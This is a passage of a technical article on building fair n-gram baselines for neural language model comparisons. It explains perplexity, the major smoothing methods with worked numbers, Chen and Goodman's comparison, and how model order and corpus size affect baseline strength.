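# Building fair n-gram baselines for comparison with neural language models

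## What an n-gram baseline is and what the comparison is meant to show

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Tokens are the units the text is split into, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single characters. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram model predicts each token from the n−1 tokens before it, using counts from a training corpus. *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* (Chen and Goodman, 1998) described n-gram models as by far the most widely used language models. Neural language models, which are networks trained to make the same kind of prediction, have since replaced them in most applications. Researchers still use n-gram models, which are well understood and need little compute, as a baseline to measure neural models against.

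The comparison is usually meant to show what the network has learned. An n-gram model is built entirely from counts of short sequences, so a network that predicts new text better seems to have learned something that such counts leave out. This inference depends on the quality of the n-gram model, and n-gram models built from the same corpus can differ a great deal.

### Counting by hand

An n-gram model predicts each token from its context, which is the preceding tokens it may use. The n is the model's order. A bigram model has order 2, a trigram model has order 3, and a 5-gram model uses four preceding tokens. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows why the context must be cut short, using the example of how likely "blue" is to follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". Even the whole web is too small to estimate this by counting what follows the full phrase,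 because people keep writing new sentences. A bigram model therefore predicts the next word from "beautifully" alone.

The simplest estimate is a ratio of two counts. Write h for the context, w for the next token and c for the number of occurrences in the corpus:

p(w | h) = c(h w) / c(h)

Chen and Goodman illustrate a bigram model with a corpus of three sentences: "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and "She read a book by Cher". To calculate the probability of a new sentence, "John read a book", the model needs five estimates, including one for the start of the sentence and one for the end.

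| Context | What follows it in the corpus | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| start of sentence | John, Mary, She | p(John) = 1/3 |
| John | read | p(read) = 1 |
| read | Moby, a, a | p(a) = 2/3 |
| a | different, book | p(book) = 1/2 |
| book | end of sentence, by | p(end) = 1/2 |

The product is 1/18, or about 0.06.

Researchers score a language model on held-out text, meaning text that played no part in its training. They use cross-entropy, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the actual next token. For a text of N tokens:

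H = −(1/N) · log₂ p(text)

Cross-entropy is measured in bits, or in nats if the logarithm is natural. Neural network researchers usually call it the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy (2^H for bits, e^H for nats), and lower is better for both. In the toy case H is log₂(18)/5, about 0.83 bits per token, and the perplexity is about 1.78. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 100 words has a perplexity of 100, so 1.78 means the model is on average slightly less uncertain than if it gave two tokens equal probability. Real text is much harder to predict. Jurafsky and Martin trained models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million, and the perplexity was 962 for single-word frequencies, 170 for bigrams and 109 for trigrams.

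### One unseen sequence

The model gives the sentence "Cher read a book" a probability of zero. No sentence in the corpus begins with "Cher", and "read" never follows "Cher", so both estimates are zero. The negative logarithm of the sentence's probability is therefore infinite, and so is the perplexity. A single unseen pair also makes the perplexity of a million-token test set infinite, however well the model predicts the other tokens.

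Most possible word sequences never appear in an n-gram model's training text. Jurafsky and Martin count 884,647 tokens and a vocabulary of 29,066 in Shakespeare's works, which makes about 844 million bigrams possible. Even if no bigram repeated, the works could contain only about 0.1% of them. Longer sequences in new text are even less likely to have appeared in training. *N-gram Language Modeling Using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio, 2017) reports results on the Penn Treebank, a standard small corpus with about a million words of training text. There, 81% of the bigrams in the test text also occur in the training text, compared with 42% of trigrams and 8.6% of 5-grams. A 5-gram model that used unsmoothed count ratios could therefore give a positive probability to fewer than one test token in ten.

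Every usable n-gram model needs smoothing, which is any method that moves probability from seen to unseen sequences so that no possible sequence gets probability zero. Without smoothing, perplexity is infinite on any text that contains an unseen sequence. Any finite perplexity depends on how the model assigns probability to unseen sequences, so no corpus has a single n-gram perplexity.

A famous argument in linguistics relies on the same zero probability for unseen sequences. In 1957, Noam Chomsky claimed that any statistical model must rule out "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same words in reverse on identical grounds, since neither had ever occurred in English. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) points out that this follows only if "statistical model" means raw counts of whole sentences, which is a very weak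 kind of model. Models that use shorter sequences distinguish the two strings. Sprouse et al. found that the joint probability of the trigrams in the reversed string was about 38 times lower than in the original.

### From a lower loss to a claim about learning

The inference that concerns researchers today is that if a network has a lower loss on held-out text than an n-gram model, which holds the token statistics of the corpus, then the network has learned something beyond those statistics. Some studies use test scores instead of loss. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), for instance, takes a clear split between neural and 5-gram models on a grammatical test to suggest that the neural models capture some structural property.

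A lower perplexity does mean that a model is in some sense closer to the truth, because the true model of any source of text has the lowest possible perplexity for that source, as Goodman (2001) notes in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*. But concluding that a network with lower perplexity has learned more than token statistics requires an unstated assumption that the n-gram model uses those statistics as well as any model could. If it doesn't, the network may do better for some other reason, and in a typical comparison there are several possible reasons.

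One difference between n-gram and neural models is how they estimate probabilities from sparse counts. Chelba and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the Penn Treebank. Their best-smoothed 5-gram model reached a perplexity of 143, while an LSTM (a recurrent network, which reads a text token by token and carries a summary forward) reached 84 with no limit on its context. An LSTM restricted to the four preceding tokens that a 5-gram model uses still reached 106. The full gap is 0.77 bits per word, and 0.43 bits of it remain when both models use the same four tokens. More than half of the LSTM's advantage on this corpus therefore does not come from long-range structure.

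When a network and an n-gram model use the same context, the network's advantage is better probabilities for combinations that the corpus rarely or never contains. In Goodman's example, the corpus may contain "party on" twenty times but never followed by "Tuesday". If "party on Monday" and "party on Wednesday" occur, a model that treats the days of the week alike can still make a sensible guess. This could be called knowledge of English or careful estimation, but it isn't unique to networks. Goodman's count models do it by sorting words into clusters. Networks also don't always estimate better. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that transformers (the architecture behind current large language models) do worse than count-based methods on artificial n-gram languages with arbitrary next-symbol probabilities, although a transformer can in principle represent any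 n-gram model.

The difference people usually have in mind is context. A neural network usually has access to a subject six words back, but a 5-gram model does not. Memory of the test document is a related but separate difference. Suppose a news story introduces a rare surname in its first line and repeats it throughout. An ordinary n-gram model's counts are fixed before testing, so the surname stays improbable to the last line. A network with a long context can raise the surname's probability after one occurrence. An n-gram model could do so too if its builder let it update its counts as it processes the document.

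Two models can differ in perplexity just because they split text into different tokens. Perplexity is an average per token, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that two perplexities are comparable only if the models have identical vocabularies. The toy sentence above has a probability of 1/18 over five tokens, which gives a perplexity of 1.78. If another model split the same sentence into seven tokens and gave it the same total probability, its perplexity would be 1.51, and it would look like the better model.

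The training text also affects the comparison. Jurafsky and Martin generated sentences from models of Shakespeare and of the *Wall Street Journal* and found no overlap between the two sets of sentences and little even in small phrases, so a count model trained on one genre predicts another poorly. A network trained on more text, or on text closer to the test set, has an advantage unrelated to how it learns. The table behind an n-gram model also grows with the corpus, and builders often discard rare sequences just to save storage, which weakens the baseline.

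A weak baseline does more harm when it fails to match the neural model than when it succeeds. In *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, Kodner and Gupta (2020) took a test that LSTMs had passed, apparently by representing syntax, and gave it to 4-gram models trained on less text. The 4-gram models showed the same pattern, though more weakly, for six of the seven sentence types. Their smaller training set strengthens the conclusion that the test cannot distinguish models that represent syntax from models that don't. If the 4-gram models had failed, the smaller training set could have explained the failure, and the result would have shown little about the LSTMs.

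A baseline can also be unfairly strong, most obviously when test text has leaked into its training corpus. Suppose the test sentence is "John read Moby Dick", which appears word for word in the toy corpus. A bigram model has a perplexity of 1.55 on it, and a 4-gram model, which uses three preceding tokens, has 1.25. The 4-gram model gives every token after "John" a probability of 1 because it is reproducing the training sentence. A researcher using such a baseline could conclude that a neural network adds nothing to token statistics when it adds a good deal. Extra training data, or training text from the same source as the test set, can also give a count model an unfair advantage, even without any copying.

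### Three meanings of "token statistics"

Even a fair comparison leaves the conclusion unclear unless "token statistics" is defined, because papers use the phrase to mean at least three things.

In the narrowest sense, an n-gram baseline is a model based on counts of short sequences, in practice up to about five tokens. Kodner and Gupta have this sense in mind when they write that an n-gram model learns only "surface collocations", meaning which words tend to appear next to each other. If a network beats a well-built 5-gram model, the result supports the claim that the network uses something other than the frequencies of five-token sequences, though that may be only a sixth token of context.

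In a wider sense, an n-gram model can use counts of sequences of any length. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) introduces the ∞-gram model, which finds the longest suffix of the context that occurs anywhere in its corpus and counts what came next. On human-written text, its predictions matched the actual next token 47% of the time, against 29% for a 5-gram model built from the same corpus, so lookup alone can recover a good part of what a 5-gram model misses. If a network had lower loss than a fair version of the ∞-gram model, that would support the more interesting claim that the network generalizes from sequences in its training text to sequences that are not there. A fair version would need smoothing, because the raw ∞-gram model also assigns zero probability to some tokens, which is why Liu and colleagues do not compute its perplexity on its own.

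N-gram statistics can also be computed over sequences with gaps. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) uses rules that drop a token from the context or let any token stand in its place, so that statistics for "the tired dog" can ignore "tired". A transformer's top choice matched that of the best-fitting rule for 79% of predictions on a corpus of simple children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia. However, Nguyen picked the rule for each context by comparing it with the transformer's own output. The rules therefore describe the transformer's predictions, but they can't be scored on new text as a rival model because they don't specify in advance which rule will apply.

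In the broadest sense, token statistics are any regularities that one can compute from tokens. Under that definition, no loss comparison could show that a network trained on text uses anything more than token statistics, since everything it computes comes from tokens. A gap in loss between the network and an n-gram baseline would support only the claim that the network uses some regularity that this particular baseline lacks.

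Writers who contrast statistics with understanding usually mean "statistics" in a narrower sense than this broadest one. Kenneth Li (2023), in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, describes surface statistics as correlations that do not reflect a causal model of the process behind the text. His example is a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The position on the board follows from the list of moves, so it is a token statistic in the broadest sense, but by Li's definition a network that tracks it has learned more than surface statistics. To test whether the network tracked the board, he and his colleagues trained small classifiers to recover the state of each square from the network's internal activations. The error rate was 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. When they altered the activations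 to represent a different board, the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on that board.

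## How smoothing and backoff turn counts into probabilities

Every smoothing method sets how much probability to take from sequences that occur in the training corpus and how to divide it among sequences that don't. Common methods differ enough in both respects to change the result of a comparison with a neural network.

One invented example can illustrate most of the formulas. Suppose the word "visited" occurs ten times in a corpus of a million words, followed by "the" five times, "Rome" three times, "a" once and "friends" once. Raw count ratios give these four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which leaves no probability for any other word. In the formulas below, h is the context, h′ is the same context without its earliest token, and c is again the number of occurrences. In a bigram model, h is a single word and h′ is empty, so p(w | h′) is a probability for w that ignores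 context.

### Adding to every count

Additive smoothing adds a constant δ, usually no greater than 1, to every count. With a vocabulary of V words:

p(w | h) = (c(h w) + δ) / (c(h) + δV)

This works tolerably well on the three-sentence corpus of the previous section, which has only 11 different words. With δ = 1, the probability of "Cher read a book" rises from zero to about 0.00003, and that of "John read a book" falls from 0.06 to about 0.0001. Chen and Goodman consider both values more reasonable than the raw ones.

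Additive smoothing works badly with a realistic vocabulary. If V is 20,000, add-one smoothing gives "the" a probability of 6/20,010 after "visited", or 0.0003, compared with a raw ratio of 0.5. The four words that did follow "visited" share 0.07% of the probability, and the rest goes to words that never followed it. Even with δ = 0.001, two thirds of the probability goes to those unseen words.

Additive smoothing gives the same probability to every word it has not seen after a given context. In Chen and Goodman's example, a corpus contains neither "burnish the" nor "burnish thou", so an additive model treats both pairs as equally likely, even though "the" is far more common than "thou". A better method would use each word's overall frequency when the pair is missing.

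### Katz: discounts from the corpus, and backoff

The Good-Turing estimate, published in 1953, uses the corpus itself to decide how much to take away. Write n_r for the number of different n-grams that occur exactly r times. An n-gram that occurs r times should then count as if it had occurred r* times:

r* = (r + 1) · n_(r+1) / n_r

Suppose the million-word corpus has 120,000 word pairs that occur once, 20,000 that occur twice, 8,000 that occur three times and 4,000 that occur four times. A pair that occurs once then counts as 2 × 20,000 / 120,000, or 0.33 of an occurrence. Two occurrences count as 1.2 and three as 2.0. The estimate reserves n₁/N of the probability, or 12%, for all unseen pairs together, where n₁ is the number of pairs that occur once and N is the size of the corpus.

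Katz smoothing (1987) combines these discounts with backoff. If w follows h r times, and r is above zero, the model uses a discounted ratio. If w never follows h, the model uses the shorter context:

p(w | h) = d_r · r / c(h), if r > 0

p(w | h) = α(h) · p(w | h′), if r = 0

The factor α(h) makes the probabilities sum to one. Katz trusted large counts and left any count above a threshold k unchanged, with k = 5 as his suggestion. For smaller counts the ratio is

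d_r = (r*/r − A) / (1 − A), where A = (k + 1) · n_(k+1) / n₁

This keeps the discounts proportional to Good-Turing's and frees the same total. If 2,500 pairs in the example corpus occur five times and 2,000 occur six times, A is 0.1. The counts of 5, 3 and 1 after "visited" become 4.78, 1.89 and 0.26, which leaves 28% of the probability for other words. Common words get more of it than rare ones, which fixes the problem with "burnish the".

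As originally defined, Katz smoothing discounts nothing when every follower of a context occurs more than k times, so a new follower still has probability zero. Chen and Goodman added artificial counts in such contexts to avoid an infinite cross-entropy. Katz smoothing also gives "a" and "friends" identical probabilities after "visited", because each followed it once. One occurrence is weak evidence, so the overall frequency of the two words should still matter.

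### Jelinek-Mercer: blending all orders

Jelinek-Mercer smoothing (1980) is interpolated, so it uses the shorter context for every prediction and not just for unseen words:

p(w | h) = λ(h) · c(h w) / c(h) + (1 − λ(h)) · p(w | h′)

The weight λ(h) should be high for a context that occurs thousands of times and low for a context that occurs once. No corpus is large enough to fit a separate weight for every context, so builders group contexts by count and fit one weight per group. They need separate text to fit the weights, because the text that supplied the counts contains no unseen n-grams, and the best weight on it is therefore always 1.

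With λ = 0.7, the model frees 30% of the probability after "visited", about as much as Katz smoothing does, but it takes the same proportion from every word. The count of 5 falls to 3.5, and a count of 1 falls only to 0.7, whereas Good-Turing would leave 0.33. A word seen once in a context often occurred there by chance, so 0.7 is too high.

Witten-Bell smoothing, which comes from text compression, uses the same idea but sets the weight of the shorter context to F(h) / (F(h) + c(h)), where F(h) is the number of different words that follow h. A context that has had many different followers is likely to have another new one. For "visited", the weight is 4/14, or 0.29.

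### Absolute discounting

Absolute discounting subtracts the same constant D, between 0 and 1, from every positive count:

p(w | h) = max(c(h w) − D, 0) / c(h) + (D · F(h) / c(h)) · p(w | h′)

The factor in front of p(w | h′) is the probability that the subtraction frees. "Visited" has 4 different followers in 10 occurrences, so a discount of 0.75 frees 4 × 0.75 / 10 = 0.30. The remaining counts are 4.25, 2.25, 0.25 and 0.25. A word that occurred once loses 75% of its count, while "the", which occurred five times, loses 15%.

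A simple estimate for the constant is D = n₁ / (n₁ + 2n₂), which gives 0.75 for the example corpus. Church and Gale found in 1991 that Good-Turing discounts are nearly the same for all counts of three or more, which supports subtracting a constant.

Absolute discounting distributes the freed 30% by overall word frequency. Chen and Goodman illustrate the problem with a corpus where "Francisco" is common but only follows "San". Because the word is common, a model that falls back on overall frequency after "visited" will give "visited Francisco" a fairly high probability, although the corpus contains good evidence that "Francisco" does not appear after other words.

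### Kneser-Ney: counting distinct preceding words

Kneser-Ney smoothing (1995) keeps the discount and changes the lower order. For a bigram model, it replaces the overall frequency of w with

q(w) = L(w) / B

where L(w) is the number of different words that precede w in the corpus, and B is the number of different word pairs. The model only relies on q(w) when the pair itself is rare or missing. What matters then is how readily w appears after a new word, and the number of words it has already followed is a better guide to that than its frequency.

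Suppose "Francisco" and "yesterday" each occur 500 times in the million-word corpus, which has 200,000 different word pairs. "Francisco" occurs only after "San", "yesterday" occurs after 200 different words, and neither occurs after "visited". Absolute discounting gives both words the same probability after "visited", 0.30 × 0.0005 = 0.00015. Kneser-Ney smoothing gives "yesterday" 0.30 × 200/200,000 = 0.0003 and "Francisco" 0.30 × 1/200,000 = 0.0000015.

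Kneser and Ney did not arrive at this formula by thinking about new contexts. They required the smoothed model to predict each word, on average over the corpus, exactly as often as it occurred there. For a bigram model with v as the preceding word, the condition is

Σ_v c(v) · p(w | v) = c(w)

Now insert the formula for absolute discounting, with q(w) as the unknown lower-order probability. The c(v) in front cancels the c(v) in each denominator:

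c(w) = Σ_v max(c(v w) − D, 0) + D · q(w) · Σ_v F(v)

The model subtracts D once for each different word that precedes w, so the sum of the discounted counts is c(w) − D · L(w). Adding up F(v) over all contexts counts every different word pair once, which gives B. So

c(w) = c(w) − D · L(w) + D · B · q(w)

and the only solution is q(w) = L(w) / B.

The lower-order distribution must return to each word the count that discounting removed. Discounting removes 0.75 of an occurrence from "Francisco", which appears in only one distinct pair, and 150 occurrences from "yesterday", which appears in 200. If the lower-order distribution used overall word frequency, it would return 75 occurrences to each. The model would then predict about 574 occurrences of "Francisco" per million words and 425 of "yesterday", although each actually occurs 500 times.

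This derivation comes from Chen and Goodman and requires the interpolated form of the model. Kneser and Ney originally used backoff and needed approximations to reach a similar result.

In higher-order models, every level below the top uses the same kind of count. For instance, the bigram level of a trigram model counts the different words that precede each word pair. Because that level is designed for rare trigrams, it would make a poor bigram model by itself. Researchers who report both bigram and trigram baselines should train the bigram model separately.

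### Three discounts instead of one

A single discount is a compromise. Chen and Goodman calculated from test text how much a model should ideally subtract from each count. The ideal discount rises quickly over the smallest counts and then levels off. Their modified Kneser-Ney smoothing therefore has separate discounts for counts of one, two, and three or more. Builders can tune them on held-out text or calculate them from the corpus. With Y = n₁ / (n₁ + 2n₂):

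D₁ = 1 − 2Y · n₂/n₁

D₂ = 2 − 3Y · n₃/n₂

D₃₊ = 3 − 4Y · n₄/n₃

The example corpus gives 0.75, 1.1 and 1.5. The table shows what remains of each count after "visited" under the methods so far.

| Method | Count of 5 | Count of 3 | Count of 1 | Probability freed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratios | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katz, k = 5 | 4.78 | 1.89 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Jelinek-Mercer, λ = 0.7 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.30 |
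| Absolute discounting and Kneser-Ney, D = 0.75 | 4.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Modified Kneser-Ney | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Modified Kneser-Ney smoothing takes the most probability away from the four words, but interpolation with the lower-order model restores part of it. "The" regains a good deal because it precedes and follows many different words.

Researchers who use a standard toolkit will probably get this version. Pibiri and Venturini (2019), in *Handling Massive N-Gram Datasets Efficiently*, call it the de facto choice and list eight software packages that support it, including KenLM and SRILM. They describe the discounts in the closed form above, which needs no tuning.

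The closed-form formulas can give poor discounts on an unusual corpus. One of Chen and Goodman's training sets, 30,000 sentences of telephone conversation, contained a long passage twice. Trigrams that should have occurred once occurred twice, so n₁ was too low and the discounts were unsuitable. Katz smoothing, which also relies on totals such as n₁, performed worse too. The version with three discounts tuned on held-out text was unaffected. Web text often contains repetition, so anyone who builds a baseline from it has reason to tune the discounts or remove the duplicates.

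### Stupid Backoff

Stupid Backoff drops the discounts. If the word w follows the history h in the corpus, its score is the raw ratio c(h w) / c(h). Otherwise, its score is 0.4 times its score after h′, which is h without its first word. Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google introduced the method in 2007 for machine translation, using corpora so large that calculating proper discounts took a lot of computation.

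The scores do not sum to one. After "visited", the scores of the four observed followers already sum to 1, and every other word adds to that. If the four words make up 7% of the corpus, the others add 0.4 × 0.93, for a total of 1.37. This hardly matters for a translation system that only needs to rank candidate sentences, but it rules the method out as a baseline for perplexity, because a perplexity calculated from these scores is too low. After "visited", the error is log₂(1.37), or about 0.46 bits per word, in the baseline's favour.

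### Chen and Goodman's comparison

Before the late 1990s, researchers had little basis for choosing between these methods. Katz had compared his method with Jelinek-Mercer smoothing on one corpus, with a test set of 100 sentences. The trigram perplexities were 88 and 89, and he concluded that his method was at least as good.

Chen and Goodman's first comparison, in 1996, used about a million words of mixed American text (the Brown corpus) and 250 million words of news. Additive smoothing did poorly and Katz and Jelinek-Mercer smoothing did well, but the comparison did not include Kneser-Ney smoothing. The 1998 and 1999 versions added it, along with three million words of telephone conversation (Switchboard) and 130 million words of broadcast news transcripts.

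The training sets ranged from about a hundred sentences to ten million. Chen and Goodman tested bigram and trigram models on all four corpora, and 4-gram and 5-gram models on newspaper text. They used an automatic search to tune each method for each training set. This tuning was essential, because a bad value for one parameter of Katz smoothing could raise cross-entropy by more than a bit per word. They scored each model by the difference between its cross-entropy and that of a simple Jelinek-Mercer model with one weight per order. When they repeated some of the experiments on ten separate samples of text, the scores varied much less between samples than between methods.

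Kneser-Ney smoothing and its modified version beat all the other methods for every corpus, training size and n-gram order. The modified version was consistently better, though the difference shrank on very large corpora. Katz and Jelinek-Mercer smoothing generally came next. Jelinek-Mercer did better with little data. For trigrams on the two large news corpora, Katz smoothing overtook it between 50,000 and 100,000 sentences, so Katz's own conclusion had depended on the size of his corpus.

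Absolute discounting performed worse than its place in the sequence above might suggest. It usually beat the simple reference model, but it matched Katz and Jelinek-Mercer smoothing only on very large training sets. It fixed one fault of Jelinek-Mercer smoothing, but it had only one adjustable parameter per n-gram order, while a Jelinek-Mercer model could have hundreds of weights. It was important mainly as the basis for Kneser-Ney smoothing. Additive smoothing performed much worse than the other methods. Chen and Goodman needed a scale reaching 4 bits per word to show its deficit on trigrams, about ten times the range they needed for the others.

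Among the smoothing methods that people took seriously, the best could beat a mediocre one by 0.2 bits per word or more, or about 15% in perplexity. In speech recognition, that difference corresponded to about one percentage point in word error rate. It is also large compared with the gaps researchers report between neural and n-gram models. If Chelba and colleagues' 5-gram baseline had been 0.2 bits worse, the gap between it and their four-word LSTM would have grown from 0.43 to 0.63 bits without any change to the network.

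#### Why low counts decide the result

Chen and Goodman then sorted the test trigrams by how often each had occurred in training. For each count, they checked whether a model gave those trigrams the right total probability and how well it divided that total among them.

Katz and modified Kneser-Ney smoothing were the most accurate in the total probability they gave to n-grams with low counts. Jelinek-Mercer smoothing gave these n-grams considerably too much, as its proportional discount would suggest. Both Kneser-Ney versions were far better than the other methods at dividing the total among individual low-count n-grams, especially trigrams that had never occurred. Chen and Goodman attribute this to the lower-order distribution, which has the most influence in these cases. The methods differed little for high counts.

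Low counts matter so much because they persist even in large corpora. With ten million sentences of newspaper text for training, unseen trigrams still accounted for about 40% of the simple reference model's cross-entropy. A method that handles low counts well will perform best overall even if it is unremarkable on higher counts. The next section covers how the rankings change with n-gram order, corpus size and pruning.

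The same analysis shows when interpolation helps. Suppose "a" and "friends" have each followed "visited" once. Backoff with absolute discounting gives both a probability of 0.025. If "a" makes up 2% of the corpus and "friends" 0.05%, the interpolated version gives them 0.031 and 0.02515. The extra probability for "a" is probably right, because a single occurrence is weak evidence of how often a word follows a context. In Chen and Goodman's tests, interpolated versions divided probability among low-count trigrams much better than backoff versions did.

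Interpolation was not always better than backoff, though. The backoff version of modified Kneser-Ney smoothing was generally closer to the right totals, and the outcome depended on which effect was stronger. The interpolated version was always better for modified Kneser-Ney smoothing, while the backoff version was always better for Witten-Bell smoothing. For absolute discounting, interpolation was better on small training sets and worse on large ones. Interpolation is therefore a good choice for a Kneser-Ney baseline, but not for every smoothing method.

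### Kneser-Ney smoothing as Bayesian inference

In 2006 Yee Whye Teh showed that subtracting a constant from the counts and counting distinct contexts both follow, approximately, from a single probabilistic model.

Teh's model treats the distribution of words after each context as a random variation on the distribution after the next shorter context. The distribution after "has visited" varies around the distribution after "visited", which varies around a distribution that ignores context. Each distribution is drawn from a Pitman-Yor process, a probability distribution over probability distributions. The process has two parameters, a discount d and a strength θ, and it suits data like word frequencies, where a few items are very common and many are rare.

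The model assumes that each occurrence of w after h came about in one of two ways. It either repeats an earlier occurrence of w after h, or it is a fresh draw from the shorter context. Write t(h w) for the number of fresh draws among the occurrences of w after h, and t(h) for the total over all words. The prediction is then

p(w | h) = (c(h w) − d · t(h w)) / (θ + c(h)) + ((θ + d · t(h)) / (θ + c(h))) · p(w | h′)

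If θ is zero and each different word that follows h has exactly one fresh draw, then t(h) equals F(h), the number of different followers, and the formula becomes interpolated Kneser-Ney smoothing with D = d. The rule for the lower order also follows from these assumptions. Only fresh draws count as evidence about the shorter context, so each different preceding word adds exactly one to the count.

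In the full model, a word that occurs often after h has probably had more than one fresh draw, so its total discount d · t(h w) is larger. This is a reason to expect frequent n-grams to need larger discounts, as in modified Kneser-Ney smoothing.

A Kneser-Ney model uses two assumptions to generalize to sequences that never occurred in its corpus. It assumes that the words likely to follow a long context are similar to those likely to follow its last few words, and that a word seen after many different words is more likely to appear after a new one. A neural network that beats this model predicts text better than these assumptions allow, which is a stronger result than beating a table of counts.

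### Smoothing for neural networks

Chen and Goodman ended their 1999 paper by remarking that almost any statistical model can and should be smoothed. A neural language model does not need smoothing to avoid zeros, because its final layer gives every token some probability. But it can still fit the training text too closely. Researchers use regularization to prevent this, which is any change to training that gives up some fit to the training text for better predictions on new text.

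Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks*, connect the two practices. They start from label smoothing, a common form of regularization that penalizes a network for straying too far from a uniform distribution over the next token. If γ is the strength of the penalty and the model is an n-gram model, training maximizes, for each context h,

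Σ_w (c(h w) + γ/V) · log p(w | h)

where V here includes the end-of-sentence token. The best p(w | h) is proportional to the term in brackets, and that is additive smoothing with δ = γ/V.

The result depends on applying the penalty once per context, as the proof does. The objective in Malagutti and colleagues' main text instead weights the penalty by how often the context occurs. With that weight, the solution would be a fixed blend of the raw ratios and a uniform distribution, which is closer to Jelinek-Mercer smoothing. Networks usually train with the penalty at every token, which corresponds to the weighted version.

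Malagutti and colleagues then extend the idea to any smoothing method. Smoothing an n-gram model makes some texts more probable than their frequency in the training data, and others less probable. Training a network on the smoothed distribution is therefore the same as training it on the original data with two extra terms, one that raises the network's probability for the first group of texts and one that lowers it for the second. The printed formula adds the second term, but the algebra requires subtracting it. In their experiments, they also gave the two terms separate weights of at most 0.5, but exact equivalence requires a weight of 1, so the regularizers they tested are derived from the smoothing methods but not strictly equivalent to them.

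The model is a transformer with 58 million parameters, trained on WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles, with regularizers based on bigram models. The perplexities are averages over five training runs.

| Regularizer based on | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 147.1 |
| Additive smoothing | 142.1 |
| Good-Turing | 141.9 |
| Jelinek-Mercer | 137.4 |
| Katz | 142.7 |
| Kneser-Ney | 142.3 |

All five smoothing methods helped, and the largest improvement was about 0.1 bits per token. The ranking differed from the one Chen and Goodman found for n-gram models. Jelinek-Mercer smoothing came first, and Kneser-Ney smoothing did no better than additive smoothing. Jelinek-Mercer also came first in German-to-English translation, scoring 33.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 32.9 without a regularizer. The ranking may differ because a network already shares information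 between similar contexts, so Kneser-Ney's careful lower-order distribution helps it less. The experiments don't test this explanation, and they cover only small datasets and bigram statistics.

Both a neural network and the n-gram baseline it is compared with can benefit from smoothing. Even the network that Malagutti and colleagues trained without a special regularizer used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and early stopping, which ends training when results on validation text stop improving. If a researcher tunes such settings for the network but runs an n-gram toolkit with additive smoothing or untuned parameters, part of the gap in results reflects the unequal effort. The researcher should tune the n-gram model's discounts on the same validation text used for the network.

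A network trained with a regularizer made from n-gram statistics learns from smoothed n-gram estimates as well as from the text. If it beats an n-gram model, some of its advantage may come from those estimates. To measure what the network learns from text alone, a researcher would have to retrain it without the regularizer and compare that version with the n-gram baseline that has the best smoothing.

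## How order, corpus size and pruning change a baseline's strength

The best smoothing method for an n-gram model depends partly on the model's order, the size of its training corpus and how many n-grams the researcher keeps. Kneser-Ney smoothing handles high orders better than Katz smoothing, but pruning most of the n-grams worsens its performance far more.

### Why a higher order stops helping

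A longer context improves a prediction only if the training text contains that context followed by the right word. Chelba and colleagues measured this on the Penn Treebank, and the table shows the percentage of n-grams in the test text that also occur in the training text.

| n | Without padding | With padding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 81 | 81 |
| 3 | 42 | 44.7 |
| 4 | 18 | 24.0 |
| 5 | 8.6 | 16.5 |
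| 6 | 5.0 | 13.7 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 11.8 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 11.5 |

Padding adds start markers before each sentence, so even the first word completes a 9-gram. The padded figures level off higher because many sentences open with the same few words. In the middle of a sentence, a 9-gram model almost never has direct evidence for the next word.

When a longer n-gram is missing from the training data, the effect of using the higher order depends on the n-gram's context. If the context is missing too, the model uses a shorter one and loses nothing. If the context occurred with other followers, the model gives them some of the probability that the right word would have had under the shorter context. With a discount of 0.75 and a context that occurred once, the right word keeps three quarters of the probability that the shorter context gave it, which adds 0.42 bits to the loss on that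 word.

Even a match at a high order may do little to improve prediction. About 80% of the test 8-grams that occur in training extend to a matching 9-gram, which suggests that many long matches are stock phrases or repeated passages, where the shorter context probably already predicts the next word well.

On this corpus, the Katz model's perplexity rises from 167 at order 5 to 182 at order 9, while interpolated Kneser-Ney smoothing gives 143 at both. Goodman attributes the difference to low counts. Higher orders produce more of them, and backoff methods estimate them poorly, especially counts of one.

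Suppose a long context occurred once in training and was followed by the same word as in the test text. Suppose also that the shorter context gives this word a probability of 0.6. With the discounts from the previous section's example corpus, Katz smoothing gives the word 0.26, because it ignores the shorter context whenever the longer n-gram exists. An interpolated model with a discount of 0.75 gives it 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70. Compared with using the shorter context alone, adding the longer one makes the Katz model 1.2 bits worse on this word and the interpolated model 0.2 bits better.

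A higher order can therefore make a baseline weaker even though it looks more demanding. The LSTM with a perplexity of 84 has an advantage of 1.12 bits per word over the 9-gram Katz model, but 0.77 bits over Kneser-Ney smoothing at either order.

### How the useful order grows with the corpus

Longer sequences recur more often in a larger corpus, so the order at which models stop improving should rise with corpus size. Goodman tested this on business news, with training sets of 100,000, one million, ten million and about 284 million words. He built models of orders 1 to 10 and order 20, and tuned their parameters on held-out text.

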